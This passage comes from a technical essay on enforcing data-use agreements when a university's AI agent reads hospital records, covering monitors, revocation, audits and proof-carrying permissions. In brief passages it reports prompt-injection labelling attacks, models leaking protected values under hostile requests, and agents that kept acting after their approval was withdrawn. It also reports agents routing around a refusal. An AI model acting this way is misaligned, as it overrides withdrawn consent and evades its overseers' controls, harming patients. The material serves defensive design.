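| Stores the result for 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 99 |
| Stores the result for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 591 |
| Before every action, but reads only the agreement | none within 30 seconds | 439 |

The client in the last row constantly checked the agreement, which still appeared valid because the connector records revocations in a separate register. Checking that register before every action added about 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or one second to a plan of 50 steps. Storing the result for five seconds removed almost all of this extra time. A five-second delay in noticing withdrawn consent would probably do little harm, but if someone had stolen the agent's credentials, 99 further requests could be serious.

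A stored result also lets work continue when the connection to H fails, so a revoked agent can continue too. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for systems of agents, the enforcement point limits this by refusing an action if its information about revocations is older than a fixed age. With a limit of one hour, a two-hour failure of H's register would stop work on all 500 records, including the 480 whose patients still consent.

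Simultaneous requests cause a different error. Suppose H allows U to have 100 records open at once and 99 are open. Two of U's agents each request another record at the same moment, and H checks both requests against the count of 99 and grants both. An ongoing test can close the extra record, as in the example of the ten users, but it cannot undo what the agent read in the meantime. H can prevent the error by making the check and the update one indivisible step, so that the second request is checked against a count of 100. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove that reserving access in this way preserves a shared limit. Zhang and colleagues' policies describe one use at a time and leave out interactions between simultaneous uses. Such interactions are still hard to define. *Specifying a Usage Control System* (Schöpp, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists concurrency, obligations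 and continuous control among the main difficulties in stating precisely what a practical system should do.

Attributes can also be wrong because someone has tampered with them. Lee and Lee made 90 separate edits to a data-sharing agreement and tested each against 344,512 possible requests. Six of the edits left the policy's text unchanged and only moved a field, such as the name of a shipment's recipient, to a less sensitive class. All six allowed requests that the system had previously refused and exempted the field from the duty to anonymise. If H used an agent to label the fields in its records, text hidden in a column name could make it mark diagnoses as public. Lee and Lee therefore let agents propose labels but require people to approve them.

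### Rules outside the model

H's deletion rule does not fit easily into UCON_ABC. The model ties obligations to a request, and someone must fulfil them before or during the use. Park and Sandhu exclude duties that exist regardless of any request. They also set aside what they call global obligations, such as a monthly usage report, which can affect only later requests. Zhang and colleagues likewise leave obligations that arise after the use to a future administrative model. If the agent's use ends when it closes the record, the duty to delete comes too late for the model to enforce.

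H can avoid this problem by defining the use as keeping a copy. The condition "date ≤ day 30" then fails at the end of day 30, and the formula requires the use to stop but does not specify how. A server can stop a video stream simply by sending no more data, but ending U's possession of a file requires software on U's server that can find every copy and erase it or make it unreadable.

Park and Sandhu call this software a client-side reference monitor but do not discuss its design. They also leave out how one party passes rights to another, and how patients could take part in decisions about their own data. They call these patients "identifiee subjects", but their model's formulas cover only the party that wants to use the data.

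### A monitor on the recipient's machine

Kelbert and Pretschner (2015) built a monitor that follows data across several computers, described in *A Fully Decentralized Data Usage Control Enforcement Infrastructure*. Their example is an insurance company. A customer requests an offer on the company's website, a clerk runs an analysis and writes a contract, and several clerks may review and revise it. If the customer declines the offer, one rule forbids any further use of the customer's data, including everything derived from it. H needs almost the same rule for patients who withdraw.

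On each computer or site, the monitor works as follows:

1. An enforcement point intercepts an event, such as opening, copying or sending a file, before it takes effect.
2. A local decision point compares the event with the policy. It can allow, block, change or delay it.
3. After the event, another component updates its map of where the data now is. If someone copies a file or loads a database entry into a program, the copy falls under the same policy.
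4. When the data moves to another monitored computer, the policy goes with it. The computers then share the facts they need through a distributed database, so a customer's refusal recorded on one computer takes effect on the others.

To protect record 217, a monitor at U would have to cover every way the record's contents could move. Kelbert and Pretschner therefore monitor system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system) as well as events inside applications. If a clerk copies a contract with a file manager, a monitor inside the word processor would miss it, but one that watches system calls would detect it.

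Even this monitor cannot make people act. Another rule requires the insurer to send exactly one offer within 30 days. The monitor can block a second offer, but if nobody sends the first by the deadline, it can only notify the chief executive. In H's case the monitor could do more, because it controls access to the files and could block them on day 31. But H's rule requires deletion, and the blocked files would still be on U's disks.

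Kelbert and Pretschner compared their decentralised monitors with a central server that makes every decision. They tested two rules on three virtual machines and a third rule on seven. The central server usually responded within 3 to 10 milliseconds, and each event needed about 1,070 bytes of communication. The decentralised monitors usually responded within 2 to 9 milliseconds, but took up to 16 milliseconds when no event was relevant to the policy, because they then had to consult the shared database for each event. They also exchanged about 1,050 bytes per second per machine when idle. The decentralised design did best when events were frequent and roughly 3 to 60% of them were relevant.

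These figures suggest that speed is not the main obstacle. The experiments measured communication and response times, not attempts to bypass the monitor, so they don't show how many leaks it would stop.

The main obstacle is trust in the machine. Kelbert and Pretschner assume that users have no administrator rights and that neither the operating system nor the monitor has security flaws. This is reasonable for an insurer that gives its clerks ready-made computers, but not for H, because U's administrators control U's server and could switch the monitor off. Kelbert and Pretschner suggest protecting the system from such attackers by anchoring it in special hardware. H would then need remote attestation to learn which software U was running.

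The monitors must also be able to reach one another. If too few respond, the system retries and then applies a fallback decision that the policy's author set in advance. H again has to choose between stopping legitimate research and allowing possible misuse.

U may have its own objections, because H's monitor would observe activity on U's server, possibly including work for other partners, and log what U's researchers do. Park and Sandhu noted that such logs need protection too. In their terms, U becomes the provider of the log and H its user, so U would need to control how H uses it. They thought this control would require either a voluntary commitment or legal enforcement, since one party usually runs the system.

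Agents built on language models make it harder to track copies. After the agent has read 500 records, any sentence it writes could contain information from one of them. If the monitor treated all the agent's later output as derived from record 217, one withdrawal could block the entire study. If it looked only for exact copies, it would miss a reworded diagnosis. *Data Flow Control* (2026) proposes rules on which database entries may flow into the result of a query, including results that go into an agent's prompt. It enforces them for single queries and leaves the agent's whole sequence of actions to future work.

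H could also keep the real values from the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a design in which the agent works with placeholders, and a trusted program checks whether the agent may output each value before inserting the real one. U's agent could fill in a form for "patient 217" without learning the patient's name. This suits tasks that only move data, but an agent that has to interpret a doctor's letter needs to read it.

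### What data spaces enforce

The most organised attempt to apply usage control between organisations is the data space, a network whose members exchange data under machine-readable agreements. Each member runs a connector, a program that negotiates agreements and transfers data. *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies* (2025) notes that the specifications of two major European initiatives, the International Data Spaces Association and Gaia-X, use ODRL for usage policies.

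H and U would first have to agree on what a policy means. ODRL lets H require that the purpose be a kind of research, but *Denotational Semantics for ODRL* (2026) points out that the language cannot determine whether "cancer genomics" qualifies. Without a separate knowledge base, the software treats the two terms as unrelated strings and returns "unknown". According to *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (2025), each system evaluates policies in its own way. One such system, described in *From Access Control to Usage Control with User-Managed Access* (2026), calculates permissions from ODRL policies and needed improvised rules for resolving conflicts. A W3C community group is drafting a common procedure. Until members adopt one, H's connector and U's connector could interpret the same agreement differently.

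Even when the parties agree on what their agreement means, the connector enforces only part of it. Lee and Lee report that the Eclipse connector checks tokens, refuses transfers that the policy does not allow and can end a transfer in progress. It does not alter the data or carry out duties such as anonymising them or deleting them after 30 days. If H used this connector, it could stop sending records to U on day 12, but only the contract would bind U to stop using its old copies, not to share them and to delete them on day 30. Such a contract works because U is an organisation that H can sue. The agent is not a party to it, and the software handling the data may be several handovers away from U.

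Lee and Lee moved some of these duties from the contract into software. Their gateway sits between the agent and a tool that retrieves trade documents, and removes protected fields from the tool's output before the language model receives it. In 105 test cases, a protected value reached the model every time when only the prompt stated the duty, and never when the gateway enforced it. The gateway also blocked all seven documents whose retention period had expired; without it, they remained readable.

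The results were much worse outside the named fields. When the protected value appeared in a free-text remark or a similar place, the gateway let it through in all seven cases the test could detect. Medical records contain many letters and notes, so H should expect the same problem.

Instructions to the model were a poor substitute. In a separate set of 895 trials with hostile requests, models given the duty only in the prompt revealed a protected value 52 times. In 27 of these, the model quoted the value while refusing the request.

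The gateway works only on data that passes through it. Lee and Lee trust the recipient's connector but not the rest of the recipient's infrastructure. Their design could therefore enforce H's duties while U's agent queries records at H. Once U has a complete copy on its disk, H must again rely on U's promise to delete it.

### Ending a session early

Organisations have more experience withdrawing access to a service than withdrawing data. Many rely on tokens that expire, but an agent can do a lot before a token expires. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found that A2A did not enforce token expiry and that some tokens remained valid for hours, so an attacker could reuse one to repeat a hotel booking.

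The Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, allows faster withdrawal of access. As *AI Identity* (2026) explains, identity providers and authorisation servers use it to send signals to subscribed services. A signal might report that someone has revoked a token or changed a credential, or that a session looks unusual. If U discovered on day 12 that an attacker had taken over its agent, U's identity server could signal H immediately, and H could end the session without waiting for the token to expire.

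CAEP does not specify which actions a token permits, so H still needs a policy for that. Its signals mainly help the organisation that still controls the service. If U warns H, H can close its own server to the agent. When a patient withdraws, H has to warn U, and U needs software that blocks use of the copy.

Many services lack even an initial check. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 reachable MCP servers, about 41% of which offered tools without any authentication. Signals about revoked tokens can't block access to these servers, because they don't require a token.

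### Applying usage control to AI agents

Wei and Xiong call UCON the closest ancestor of their model for AI agents. They say it lacked two things: a subject that chooses its own operations, and effects in other people's systems. Park and Sandhu could treat the subject as a person with a known request, such as playing a song, but U's agent decides during the task which requests to make. Wei and Xiong therefore propose granting authority over effects, such as which data the agent may disclose and to whom, rather than over a list of tools. They have specified the model but not yet tested it in operation.

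The agent itself may also change. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) asks whether an authorisation should survive a change to the agent's model, its memory or the software around it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes tying permission to evidence, which avoids both ignoring this question for a whole session and reconsidering it at every action. Suppose H lets U's agent work unsupervised because it passed a test for leaks. If U replaces the model, that evidence no longer applies, and the agent may have to work under supervision until it passes again.

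Shajari also deals with queued actions. Each version of the agent's authority has a number, called an epoch. In his example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. The enforcement point rejects the old order, and the agent must apply again. Shajari tested the design only with a simulated broker.

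Experiments with current models suggest that agents need such a check. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five models tasks in which someone withdrew an approval after the agent had read it. The prompt stated the authorisation rule. When nobody told the models about the withdrawal, all five usually completed the task anyway, even where they could have discovered the change by checking. A timely notice prevented nearly all such actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

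The remedy is to check the approval in the same indivisible step that carries out the action. In Santos-Grueiro's software-development tests, agents built on the three stronger models tried to publish code after losing permission. A service that checked only whether the code had changed published it in all twelve cases, while one that also checked the approval published it in none. In eleven of the twelve cases, the agents then published to a test site for which they had separate permission, so the refusal did not end their work. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

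The service must also check that the facts it relies on concern the same approval. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and someone grants approval 4 for that version and then revokes it. Approval 3 is still active, and approval 4 covers the current version. A service that checked separately for an active approval and for an approval covering the current version would find both, although version 8 has no active approval.

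Santos-Grueiro's method protects actions that a service can still refuse, such as a payment or a publication, but not information that the agent has already received. If U's agent read record 217 on day 3, H could still use the method on day 12 to stop the agent from adding the patient to a results table on H's server.

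## The case for letting agents act and auditing them later

H cannot block what U does with a copy on U's own disk, but H can require U to account for that use afterwards. Etalle and Winsborough (2007) argue for this approach in *A posteriori compliance control* because preventive mechanisms are inflexible when something unexpected happens, and most either support few kinds of policy or stop working once data move to another system. The paper therefore proposes to enforce policies "not by preventing unauthorized use, but rather by deterring it". If U expects an auditor to find violations and a penalty to follow, it has a reason to comply wherever the data are.

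They see deterrence as a complement to prevention, and they keep one check at the start. Their system releases data only to users who are subject to penalties and whose computers an auditor can examine. Before the first read, H would check that U keeps logs, will show them to an auditor and has accepted liability for violations. H would then let the agent work.

### The cost of refusing

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, had already argued that security systems limit the risks of granting access, but their designers rarely consider "the risks of not granting access". In his example of an unexpected event, an employee with a deadline arrives early and finds that nothing prints because someone has changed the printer's configuration file. The administrator cannot be found. A rule against editing that file is usually sensible, but here it makes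 the employee miss the deadline. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, describe too little access as, in effect, a denial of service to people trying to do their jobs.

Povey divides actions into legitimate ones, which the rules explicitly allow, dangerous ones, which they explicitly forbid, and questionable ones, which may be proper but need rights the user does not normally have. A conventional system refuses questionable actions. Povey's "optimistic" system allows and records them for an administrator to judge later, but still blocks dangerous actions. H might class reading any of the 500 records as legitimate and sending one outside U as dangerous. A questionable action might be opening the record of a participant's sister, who is not in the study, to see whether a disease runs in the family.

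The approach assumes that users generally behave well, that questionable actions are rare and that an administrator can repair any damage. Suppose one in 100 questionable requests is improper, and each mistaken refusal wastes an hour of work. Allowing all 100 saves 99 hours, so it is worthwhile if the damage from the improper request takes less than 99 hours to repair.

To make repair possible, Povey allows a questionable action only if a second action, called a compensating transaction, can return the data to a valid state. The system must also identify the user and keep a log, which nobody can overwrite, of everything needed to reverse the action. His prototype, tudo, did this for files on the Solaris operating system. When a user opened a file to change it, tudo saved a copy, and at the end of the session it stored the differences between the copy and the edited file. An administrator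 could later use these differences to restore the original.

Restoring a file does not undo what others did with it in the meantime. Povey gives the example of a user who loosens the permissions on the system's password file. He thought optimistic control suited urgent, collaborative work such as health care, and conventional control suited accounting, where the risk of fraud is greater. However, his compensating transactions can repair altered data but cannot undo a disclosure.

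### A logic for audits

An auditor also needs a definite test of whether an action was permissible. Cederquist, Corin and colleagues developed one in *An Audit Logic for Accountability* (2005). They argue that active enforcement is infeasible in many settings, and assume that the system grants every request at once. An agent may log its actions, and an authority may later demand a proof that the agent had permission. The authority can differ between audits, and a group of ordinary agents can take the role.

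Three functions connect actions with permissions:

- obs(act) is the set of agents that can observe an action.
- po(act, a), the proof obligation, is what agent a must prove to justify the action.
- concl(act, a) is what agent a may conclude after observing the action.

The model always includes two actions, creating data and sending someone a policy. Designers can add others, such as reading. The table shows the values for the two standard actions and possible values for reading a record on H's server.

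| Action | Who observes it | What the acting agent must prove | What an observer may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| a creates data d | a | nothing | a concludes "a owns d" |
| a sends policy φ to b | a and b | "a says φ to b" | b concludes "a says φ to b" |
| a reads d on H's server | a and H | mayRead(a, d) | nothing |

The formula "a says φ to b" has a different meaning for each party. For a, it is the permission to send φ to b. For b, it is a reason to rely on φ and leave the responsibility with a. The "says" rule expresses this second meaning:

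from "a says φ to b", b may infer φ.

If H sends U's agent permission to read record 217, the agent may rely on it without checking whether H had the right to give it, and H is accountable if H had no such right. An agent may still choose which messages to act on. In the paper's example, Bob acts on the policy "fire Charlie" only if it comes from his boss, even though a colleague who sent it would bear the responsibility.

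The owner of data may issue any policy about them. Other agents may pass on only the permissions they have been allowed to pass on, or narrower versions of these. *An Audit Logic for Accountability (Extended Version)*, unlike the shorter edition, also requires the narrower version to follow from the original permission alone. Otherwise, an agent with the right to pass on one permission could use it to pass on unrelated ones.

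A log entry has three parts,

⟨act, conds, obligs⟩,

namely the action, the conditions that held at the time and the obligations that the agent has fulfilled or promises to fulfil. The agent obtains the conditions as signed facts from a trusted source. It accounts for a logged action if it meets three requirements:

1. It supplies a valid proof of whatever po demands, using only the conditions and obligations in that entry.
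2. It has carried out and logged every obligation whose deadline has passed.
3. Every action that the proof relies on took place, and the agent was able to observe it.

Logging is voluntary, but agents have an interest in keeping a log. If the auditor learns of an action the agent did not log, the auditor tests it as ⟨act, ∅, ∅⟩, with no conditions or obligations. A read that was proper only because it took place before day 30 would fail this test, since the agent could no longer show when it happened.

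### An audit that U's agent passes

Let h be H's agent, u be U's agent and d be record 217. H sends u the policy

φ = (consent(d) ∧ inTime(u)) → (?deleted(u, d) → mayRead(u, d)).

This permits u to read the record if the patient consents and the 30 days have not run out, provided that u also deletes it. The question mark means that one deletion can cover any number of reads. An exclamation mark would require a separate act for every read, which would suit a fee charged per read.

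An auditor examines u on day 31. The log contains three relevant entries:

- On day 1, u received φ from h.
- On day 3, u read d. The entry includes consent(d) and inTime(u), both signed by H's server, and a promise to delete d by the end of day 30.
- On day 30, u deleted d.

The auditor has found the read in H's database log and asks u to prove mayRead(u, d). The proof has four steps:

1. u received φ from h, so "h says φ to u".
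2. By the "says" rule, φ holds.
3. The two signed conditions satisfy the first part of φ, which leaves ?deleted(u, d) → mayRead(u, d).
4. The logged obligation satisfies the remaining requirement, which leaves mayRead(u, d).

The auditor checks these steps, confirms that h sent the message and finds the deletion in the log. u passes.

But the proof relied on a message from h, and h needed permission to send it. The auditor therefore asks h to prove "h says φ to u". h shows that it created d, which makes it the owner and entitles it to issue any policy about d. Creating data requires no proof, so the audit ends. Cederquist and colleagues show that an audit that follows a chain back this way always finishes, and that the order in which the auditor questions the agents does not affect the result.

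### An audit that U's agent fails

Suppose instead that on day 15 u sends record 217 and the policy mayRead(c, d) to c, the agent of a company that labels medical text. The company's storage provider logs that c opened the file, and an auditor asks c to justify opening it.

c received the policy from u, so "u says mayRead(c, d) to c", and the "says" rule gives mayRead(c, d). c passes, and the auditor turns to u, which must prove "u says mayRead(c, d) to c". The most that u can derive from φ is mayRead(u, d), which lets it read the record but not give permission to anyone else. u does not own the record either, so it has no proof and fails.

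H did not need to write a rule against sharing. The policy language cannot express a prohibition, but it requires a proof for every permission that an agent passes on. If H had wanted the company to have the record, it would have sent u the policy "u says mayRead(c, d) to c".

However, whoever creates a file controls it, as in Schneider's access matrix. U's agent could therefore copy the record into a new file, d′, log the file as its own creation and issue any policy about it. *Flexible Access Control for Dynamic Collaborative Environments* (Dekker, 2009) describes this as a well-known problem. The proof would be formally valid, so to catch this the auditor would have to notice that d′ was a copy.

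### What the auditor cannot see

Cederquist and colleagues concede that agents can easily misbehave, at the risk that someone traces them, and that an authority can judge only what it can observe. Let tr be the sequence of all actions that took place, S(u) the actions in u's log and E the actions for which the auditor has evidence. Then

S(u) ⊑ E ⊑ tr,

where ⊑ means that the sequence on the right contains every action on the left, in the same order. Witnesses can add to E what u left out of its log. But if u copies record 217 from one of U's disks to another, and neither u nor anyone else reports it, the copy belongs to tr but not to E. u can pass the audit with the second copy still in place.

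An honest agent can make sure that it passes every audit, whatever evidence the authority holds. Before each action it checks that it could prove it has permission, then fulfils any obligation that is due and logs what it will need later. However, passing an audit does not prove that an agent is honest, because a dishonest agent also passes if the evidence against it is missing.

The theory also depends on secure logging and on messages whose senders cannot later deny them. Cederquist and colleagues implemented the program that checks proofs but left both to future work. Without them, u could log a deletion that never happened.

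They also left open how to handle revocation. A policy could require the agent to check a flag showing whether its permission still stands, but they considered it unrealistic to check a flag held on another agent's system. In φ, consent(d) serves as this flag. After a patient withdraws consent on day 12, u could no longer get a signed statement of consent, so any later read would fail an audit. But if u opened its old copy, the only evidence of the read would be on U's own computers.

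### From the logic to the hospital ward

Dekker, who helped write the 2005 paper, developed the approach in his doctoral thesis as "audit-based compliance control". He assumes that auditors can observe the critical actions through a trail that nobody can forge or bypass, and that users cannot disappear before they have accounted for their actions. He considers these assumptions realistic for a hospital or a consultancy, but not for an online video store with thousands of customers on several continents. A hospital would still need ordinary access control to keep outsiders away.

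H and U fall between these cases. U will still exist on day 31, but it could shut down its agent on day 29 and start another. H would therefore have to hold U accountable, whichever agent did the reading. H's auditor might also miss critical actions on U's computers.

The thesis also divides the work of an audit. Finding a proof can be hard, so the agent under audit has to do it, using a search program. Checking a proof is much easier, and the auditor can use a program short enough for people to inspect by hand. Dekker showed that a suitable search will find a proof if one exists. If none does, the search may run forever, so an auditor would need to set a deadline.

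Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle, in *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*, applied the method to electronic health records. In their example, Alice arrives ill at a hospital while her own doctor is off duty. Another doctor, Diana, reads and updates her record and tells a nurse, Natalie, to give her a drug. Diana has no recorded consent from Alice and has not formally authorised Natalie, so a conventional system might have stopped them both. Half an hour later, Alice feels better and authorises Diana, who authorises Natalie at the end of the shift. Both log these permissions and can then justify what they did.

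The audit works because the test in the 2005 paper requires the permission to exist by the time of the audit, not necessarily before the action. This is useful in an emergency but open to abuse. If U's agent read records outside the study, U could press someone at H to approve the reads before the auditor arrived. H would need a rule on which permissions may be granted after the action, and timestamps to apply it.

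The "says" rule carries a similar risk. Dekker and colleagues point out that a malicious user can give out permissions he has no right to give, and so set off a cascade of actions by others who rely on them. Each of those users could pass an audit, as the labelling company's agent did, while more and more people read the record. The researchers suggest that users could also check the reputation of whoever sends them a permission.

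They acknowledge that their method "does not prevent misbehavior" and is unsuitable for military systems, for example. In its defence, they point out that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not require hospitals to eliminate every risk of incidental disclosure. This is a weak argument where misuse is deliberate, because an incidental disclosure is a by-product of a permitted one. A better argument is that HIPAA entitles patients to an account of certain disclosures over the previous six years, which an automated audit could help produce.

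Dekker reports that the designers of AORTA, the Dutch national infrastructure for exchanging health records, similarly let all doctors access records but required them to be able to account for their use. A regulator may still object to access that is too broad. In *Deficiencies in how healthcare providers control staff access to patient journal data*, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection found that seven of eight care providers had not limited staff access to what was strictly necessary for their work.

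### Emergency override in practice

Many hospitals combine access controls with later review through an emergency override known as "break the glass". *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) describes how a clinician can bypass the normal controls in a true emergency but must give a reason. The system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it afterwards. Hospital records can therefore show how often people use the override and whether anyone reviews its use.

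Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, studied the access logs of a hospital whose record system relied heavily on exceptions. They found that exceptions were used too often and too widely to count as exceptional. The logs were too large, and many of the stated reasons too uninformative, for auditing for misuse to be feasible. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study of access control in Norway in which staff had used self-authorisation to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users had done so.

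The most detailed evidence on reviews comes from Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office. Its report *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* (2014) covers how four large hospital trusts controlled access to electronic patient records. The auditors examined documents from 2011 to 2013, sent the trusts written questions and tested the record system in four departments at each trust. They watched hospital employees carry out tasks in the system and recorded the results.

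Staff at these trusts could open the records of patients currently in their care without giving a reason. For other patients, many could extend their own access by entering a reason, and two of the trusts also had a separate emergency override. All four systems accepted any word or character as a reason, so a reviewer could not tell whether the need had been real. At the University Hospital of North Norway, when one employee extended access to a record, other staff could also open it for 24 hours.

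The trusts reviewed very little of this activity:

| Trust | Reviews of access logs | Recorded deviations in the record system, 2011–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo University Hospital | Twice a year for prominent patients, and when patients were suspicious | about 6–15 |
| Helse Bergen | Monthly for emergency override, otherwise sporadic | 159 |
| St. Olavs Hospital | About 10 a year | 5 |
| University Hospital of North Norway | 45 in three years | 22 |

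Oslo alone reported more than 100 million look-ups a year. If the rate was similar throughout the period, it recorded at most 15 deviations in over 300 million look-ups. This doesn't show that misuse was rare, because the trusts considered their own figures uncertain, three of them reported that staff under-reported deviations, and all four thought their log reviews unlikely to reveal snooping. St. Olavs said the cases it had found came from specific suspicions and tips from patients.

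The figures also don't measure what share of overrides was improper, because a "deviation" was any handling of health information that broke the law or internal procedures, whether or not it involved an override. The reviews were not random samples either, so a trust that checked more thoroughly could record more deviations without having more misuse.

The 22 deviations in North Norway led to two dismissals and nine written warnings, while the other trusts had no overview of the consequences. But a penalty deters people only if they expect to be identified. In three of the four departments tested at Oslo, staff had borrowed one another's user names and passwords, so actions could be logged under the wrong person's name.

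H could avoid some of these problems because a program can check formal proofs, whereas Norwegian reviewers had to interpret what staff had typed. Suppose five of the agent's 500 reads were improper. A person with time to examine 50 reads chosen at random would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. A program could check the proofs for all 500 and would find all five if the facts in the log were true and the policy covered the reason the reads were improper.

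The policy might not cover the purpose of an action. Cederquist and colleagues leave purpose out of their language, although some other privacy languages include it. If U's agent read record 217 on day 3 for a marketing project, it could present the same valid proof as it would for research. An auditor would have to find out what U did with the results to tell the difference.

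## Combining the approaches by making agents justify each act

In the audit logic of Cederquist and colleagues, an agent has to produce a proof only when an auditor asks for one. The agent could instead build the proof before acting and attach it to the action. H's server could then check the proof before releasing a record, and an auditor could check the same proof on day 31.

The idea comes from proof-carrying authorisation, a form of access control that dates from the late 1990s. In the usual design, which *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) applies to high-risk actions by AI systems, an untrusted requester supplies credentials and a logical derivation, and a trusted verifier checks whether the derivation supports the request. U's agent might present a signed consent form, a signed statement from H that U belongs to the study, and the steps that lead from these to "U's agent may read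 record 217". *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) describes a web version, built by Bauer, Schneider and Felten, that retrieves policies from several hosts while it constructs the proof. As in the audit logic, checking a proof is easier than finding one. However, *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic* (2023), whose example is access to a patient's medical records, notes that the verifier needs access to all the policies and that proofs can become very long.

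H and U could not give a verifier all the policies, because some are confidential and nobody has a complete list. JustAct, the framework by Esterhuyse and colleagues, is designed for this situation. An agent collects enough policy to justify one action and attaches the collection to that action. Anyone who sees the collection and knows which shared rules were in force can check the action without seeing any other policy.

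### Statements, agreements and actions

Agents in JustAct communicate by messages, each of which has an author and contains a policy written as logical rules. A message becomes a statement when its author issues it, either to everyone or to chosen recipients. In a real network, the author would sign it so that recipients could detect a forgery. Other agents may pass a statement on, but they cannot issue one in the author's name.

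An agreement is a message that the participants have adopted together, such as the rules of a research consortium. Every agent must know which agreements are in force, but each agent may know only some of the statements.

An action is an agent's recorded decision to do something that the policies regulate, such as reading a data set. It names the agent responsible (the actor), one agreement (the basis) and any number of other messages. Together these form its payload:

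payload = the basis + the other messages + the fact that this agent is the actor.

The system adds the actor's name automatically so that policies can refer to it. For example, if a statement contains the rule "error if actor dan", Dan can never use that statement to justify an action.

JustAct works with any policy language that meets certain requirements. The case study uses one called Slick, which Esterhuyse (2025), in *Specification-Centric Multi-Agent Systems*, presented in his doctoral thesis. A Slick rule gives a conclusion followed by its conditions. H and U could adopt an agreement with this rule:

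error if Agent reads Record and not hospital says (Agent may read Record).

Words that begin with a capital letter are variables. The fact "error" has a special role, because a policy that implies it is invalid.

The word "says" identifies who made a claim. If U's agent, u, states "u may read record217", the system adds "u says (u may read record217)" to the policy. The agreement in the case study requires the same claim from the hospital, so u cannot give itself permission. The agent might try to get around this by writing "hospital says (u may read record217)" in its own message. The agreement therefore invalidates any policy containing a message in which one agent writes what another "says".

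### The three tests of permission

An action is permitted if it passes three tests:

1. It is valid: the rules in its payload, taken together, do not imply "error".
2. It is sourced: the authors really issued all the messages in its payload.
3. It is based: the agreement that it names is in force.

For an action a and a state of the system c,

permitted(c, a) = valid(a) ∧ sourced(c, a) ∧ based(c, a).

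The state c records the statements agents have made, the actions they have taken and the agreements in force. Validity depends only on the contents of the payload, not on c.

Suppose u wants to read record 217. The action's payload contains the agreement above, H's statement "u may read record217" and u's own statement "u reads record217", which describes the intended effect. The action passes all three tests. The table shows how three variations fail.

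| Variation | Valid | Sourced | Based |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes |
| u leaves out H's permission | no | yes | yes |
| u invents a permission in H's name | yes | no | yes |
| H and U have since replaced the agreement | yes | yes | no |

The test of validity must give everyone the same answer, which rules out some well-known languages. Esterhuyse and colleagues give an example using Prolog, a logic programming language in which some calculations never finish. Amy processes Bob's medical data and justifies this with a Prolog policy that she has checked. Three hours later, an auditor runs the same check and it times out. The auditor cannot tell whether the policy is invalid or whether Amy wrote it so that the check would time out, and so does not know whether to punish her. Slick avoids this problem by limiting the number of steps in a calculation, to 30,000 in the latest version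 of the case study, and treating a policy that exceeds the limit as invalid for everyone.

Slick must also handle contradictions, because the rules in a payload may come from agents who know little about one another's policies. Suppose Amy's only rule makes her the leader whenever Bob leads, Bob's only rule makes him the leader whenever Amy does not lead, and Dan's policy states that Dan leads. If Amy leads, Bob must lead, but Bob leads only if Amy does not. Some logic languages would give no useful answer to any question about these rules. Slick marks the claims about Amy and Bob as unknown and still concludes that Dan leads. Permission checks treat an unknown fact as not true.

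### Why later statements cannot refute a permission

The main theorem in JustAct concerns what happens to a permission as agents make further statements. Let c′ be a later state that retains all the statements and actions in c. Then

permitted(c, a) ∧ based(c′, a) → permitted(c′, a).

If an action is permitted now and its agreement is still in force later, the action is still permitted then. The proof covers each test in turn. The payload does not change, so it remains valid. Nobody can undo having made a statement, so the action remains sourced. The agreement is still in force by assumption, so the action remains based.

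This result holds because an auditor in JustAct judges each action only on its own payload, which nobody can add to afterwards. It would not hold if the auditor used all the policies that exist at the time of the audit. Slick allows conditions with "not", so a new rule can overturn an earlier conclusion. For instance, the rule "sun if not clouds" implies that there is sun until someone adds "clouds".

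If the participants replace the agreement, agents can no longer use the old one to justify new actions. An earlier action still counts as compliant if it was permitted when the agent took it. An auditor on day 31 therefore has to know when u acted and which agreement was in force then.

The theorem lets u check its own action on day 3 and know that a later auditor who applies the same tests to the same facts will agree. The agent does not have to ask H or wait for a central decision, but it has to keep the justification for as long as someone might audit the action. Other agents can delete statements they no longer need.

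The auditor's work is also simpler than in the audit logic, where an auditor who has checked u's proof must then ask H to justify the permission it sent. In JustAct, H's statement is already in the payload and the agreement determines whether H had the authority to make it, so the auditor can cover the whole chain in one check.

Late permissions are harder to judge than missing ones. If nobody has issued a message by day 31, nobody had issued it by day 3, so an action on day 3 that relied on it was a violation. But if the message exists on day 31, H may have issued it on day 20 to excuse a read on day 3. A lenient auditor could assume that the permission came first. This assumption is safe in the prototype, which rejects an action if the actor has not yet received every message in the payload.

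### Withdrawing a permission

Permanence makes it harder to withdraw consent. Suppose a patient withdraws consent on day 12 and H issues a new statement that u may no longer read the record. Under the agreement above, u can leave this statement out of its payload and keep using the old permission, which H did issue, and the new read would pass all three tests.

*Beyond Policy Engines* describes the same weakness in proof-carrying authorisation. A proof that a requester has sufficient credentials does not necessarily show that anyone identified and checked every applicable restriction. The paper suggests that designers could add a trusted inventory of restrictions and a set of compulsory queries, so that the requester would also have to prove that nothing is missing. In JustAct, the agreement can partly serve this purpose because every permitted action must include it.

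H and U could, for example, use a separate agreement for each day. The one for day 13 would contain the fact "today is day13" and this rule:

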